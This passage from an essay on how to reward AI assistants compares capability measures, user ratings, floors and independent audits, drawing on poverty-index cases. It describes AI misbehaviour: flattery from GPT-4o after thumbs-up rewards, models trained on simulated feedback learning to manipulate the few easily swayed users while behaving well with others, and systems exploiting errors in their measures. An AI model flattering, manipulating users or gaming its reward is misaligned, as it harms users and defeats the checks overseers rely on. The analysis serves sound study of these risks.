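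The third premise is still the easiest to dispute, because it depends on what the system can influence. Colombia's housing ministry could hardly have improved its indicators without building houses where poor people lived. An assistant scored on how independent its users say they feel could talk them into giving better answers. This would work less well if a visiting nurse checked whether they could cook and get dressed. The argument is therefore strongest where the system can influence the measurement more easily than it can improve people's lives.

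Heitzig and Potham's precaution is to make the system search less hard. Their scores are negative, with values nearer zero being better, and the system chooses an action with expected score Q with a probability proportional to

(−Q)^(−β)

where β is now a setting for how strongly the system favours high scores. Suppose 99 honest actions score −1 and one action that exploits an error in the measure scores −0.1. When β is 1, the system picks the exploit 9 percent of the time. When β is 5, it picks it 99.9 percent of the time. A low β gives real protection, but it also makes the system less useful. At β = 1, the system would choose an honest action that scores −2 half as often as one that scores −1.

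### Preference ratings are proxies too

A supporter of capability measures can reply that every premise applies equally to people's ratings. Ratings are a proxy for benefit, and developers already optimise heavily for them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI wrote afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the signal limiting flattery. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

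In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This would not be visible in average ratings, just as Farah's loss of electricity was not visible in the headcount.

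So the objection to capability rewards does not by itself favour preference ratings. The developer has to judge which proxy fails less, and they fail in different ways. Flattery can raise a rating, but it cannot help an undernourished person gain weight. Dina's lack of electricity does not affect M0, but she could mention it if asked.

There is little direct evidence on whether ratings or a capability measure is the better target. In the grid experiments by Yang and colleagues, the most capable assistant harmed the bystander far less often when it pursued the user's empowerment than when it tried to infer the user's goal. This favours measuring options over guessing preferences, but only in a simulation where figures push boxes. A proper test would train one assistant on ratings and another on a capability measure, and follow the users of both for months. No such trial seems to exist yet.

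### Reward, floor or audit

A developer can use a capability measure without making it a reward. It could use the measure to set a floor that the system must not breach while pursuing another objective, as London and Heidari do with their thresholds. Or it could have an outsider measure how people fare afterwards, and keep the results out of training.

The advantage of using the measure as a reward is that, unlike the other two uses, it gives the system an incentive to improve people's lives. The best results so far come from narrow tasks, such as coding with the assistant that left choices to the programmer. In that task, the measure was close to what people wanted, and the programmer could see at once when the assistant got it wrong.

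A floor requires less of the measure. Under a rule that nobody may acquire a new deprivation, the optimiser could not take Farah's electricity, however much the transfer improved M0. A similar rule for each deprivation in Mexico would have raised an alarm about health care by 2020, but the poverty rate was still the main news in later years. However, a floor gives no credit for helping anyone above it, so a system may let people drift down until they are just above it. A strict floor can also block every option. For example, moving a clinic might help thousands of people but leave one village without care.

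The evidence for floors in AI is mostly theoretical. Heitzig and Potham's protection for a person's last choice is a mathematical result that they did not test on a system dealing with real people. A floor also uses the same proxies as a reward, so a system optimizing for another goal can search for ways to harm people that the floor does not measure.

The evidence is strongest for audits. In the Turkish trial of AI tutors, only a separate exam taken without AI revealed the harm. CONEVAL caught an implausible jump in incomes because it had its own staff and its own reasons to check. In both cases, the people checking the score were not trying to improve it.

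But an audit only helps if someone acts on it. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results looked good.

An audit can also gradually become a target. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best result. If all 20 are equally good and the audit has random error, the released version will look better than it is by about 1.9 standard deviations of that error, on average. Measuring it again on new users removes this bias. But if the developer keeps adjusting its assistant to pass, the auditor also has to change some of the questions. Keeping the new questions secret conflicts with the case for openness, since people can only object to a measure they can see. A reasonable compromise is to publish the dimensions,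 weights and results, but not the next round's questions or the names of the people who will answer them.

The auditor also needs protection from the people its findings embarrass. Mexico needed a constitutional reform to abolish CONEVAL, but a company that hires its own auditor can let the contract run out.
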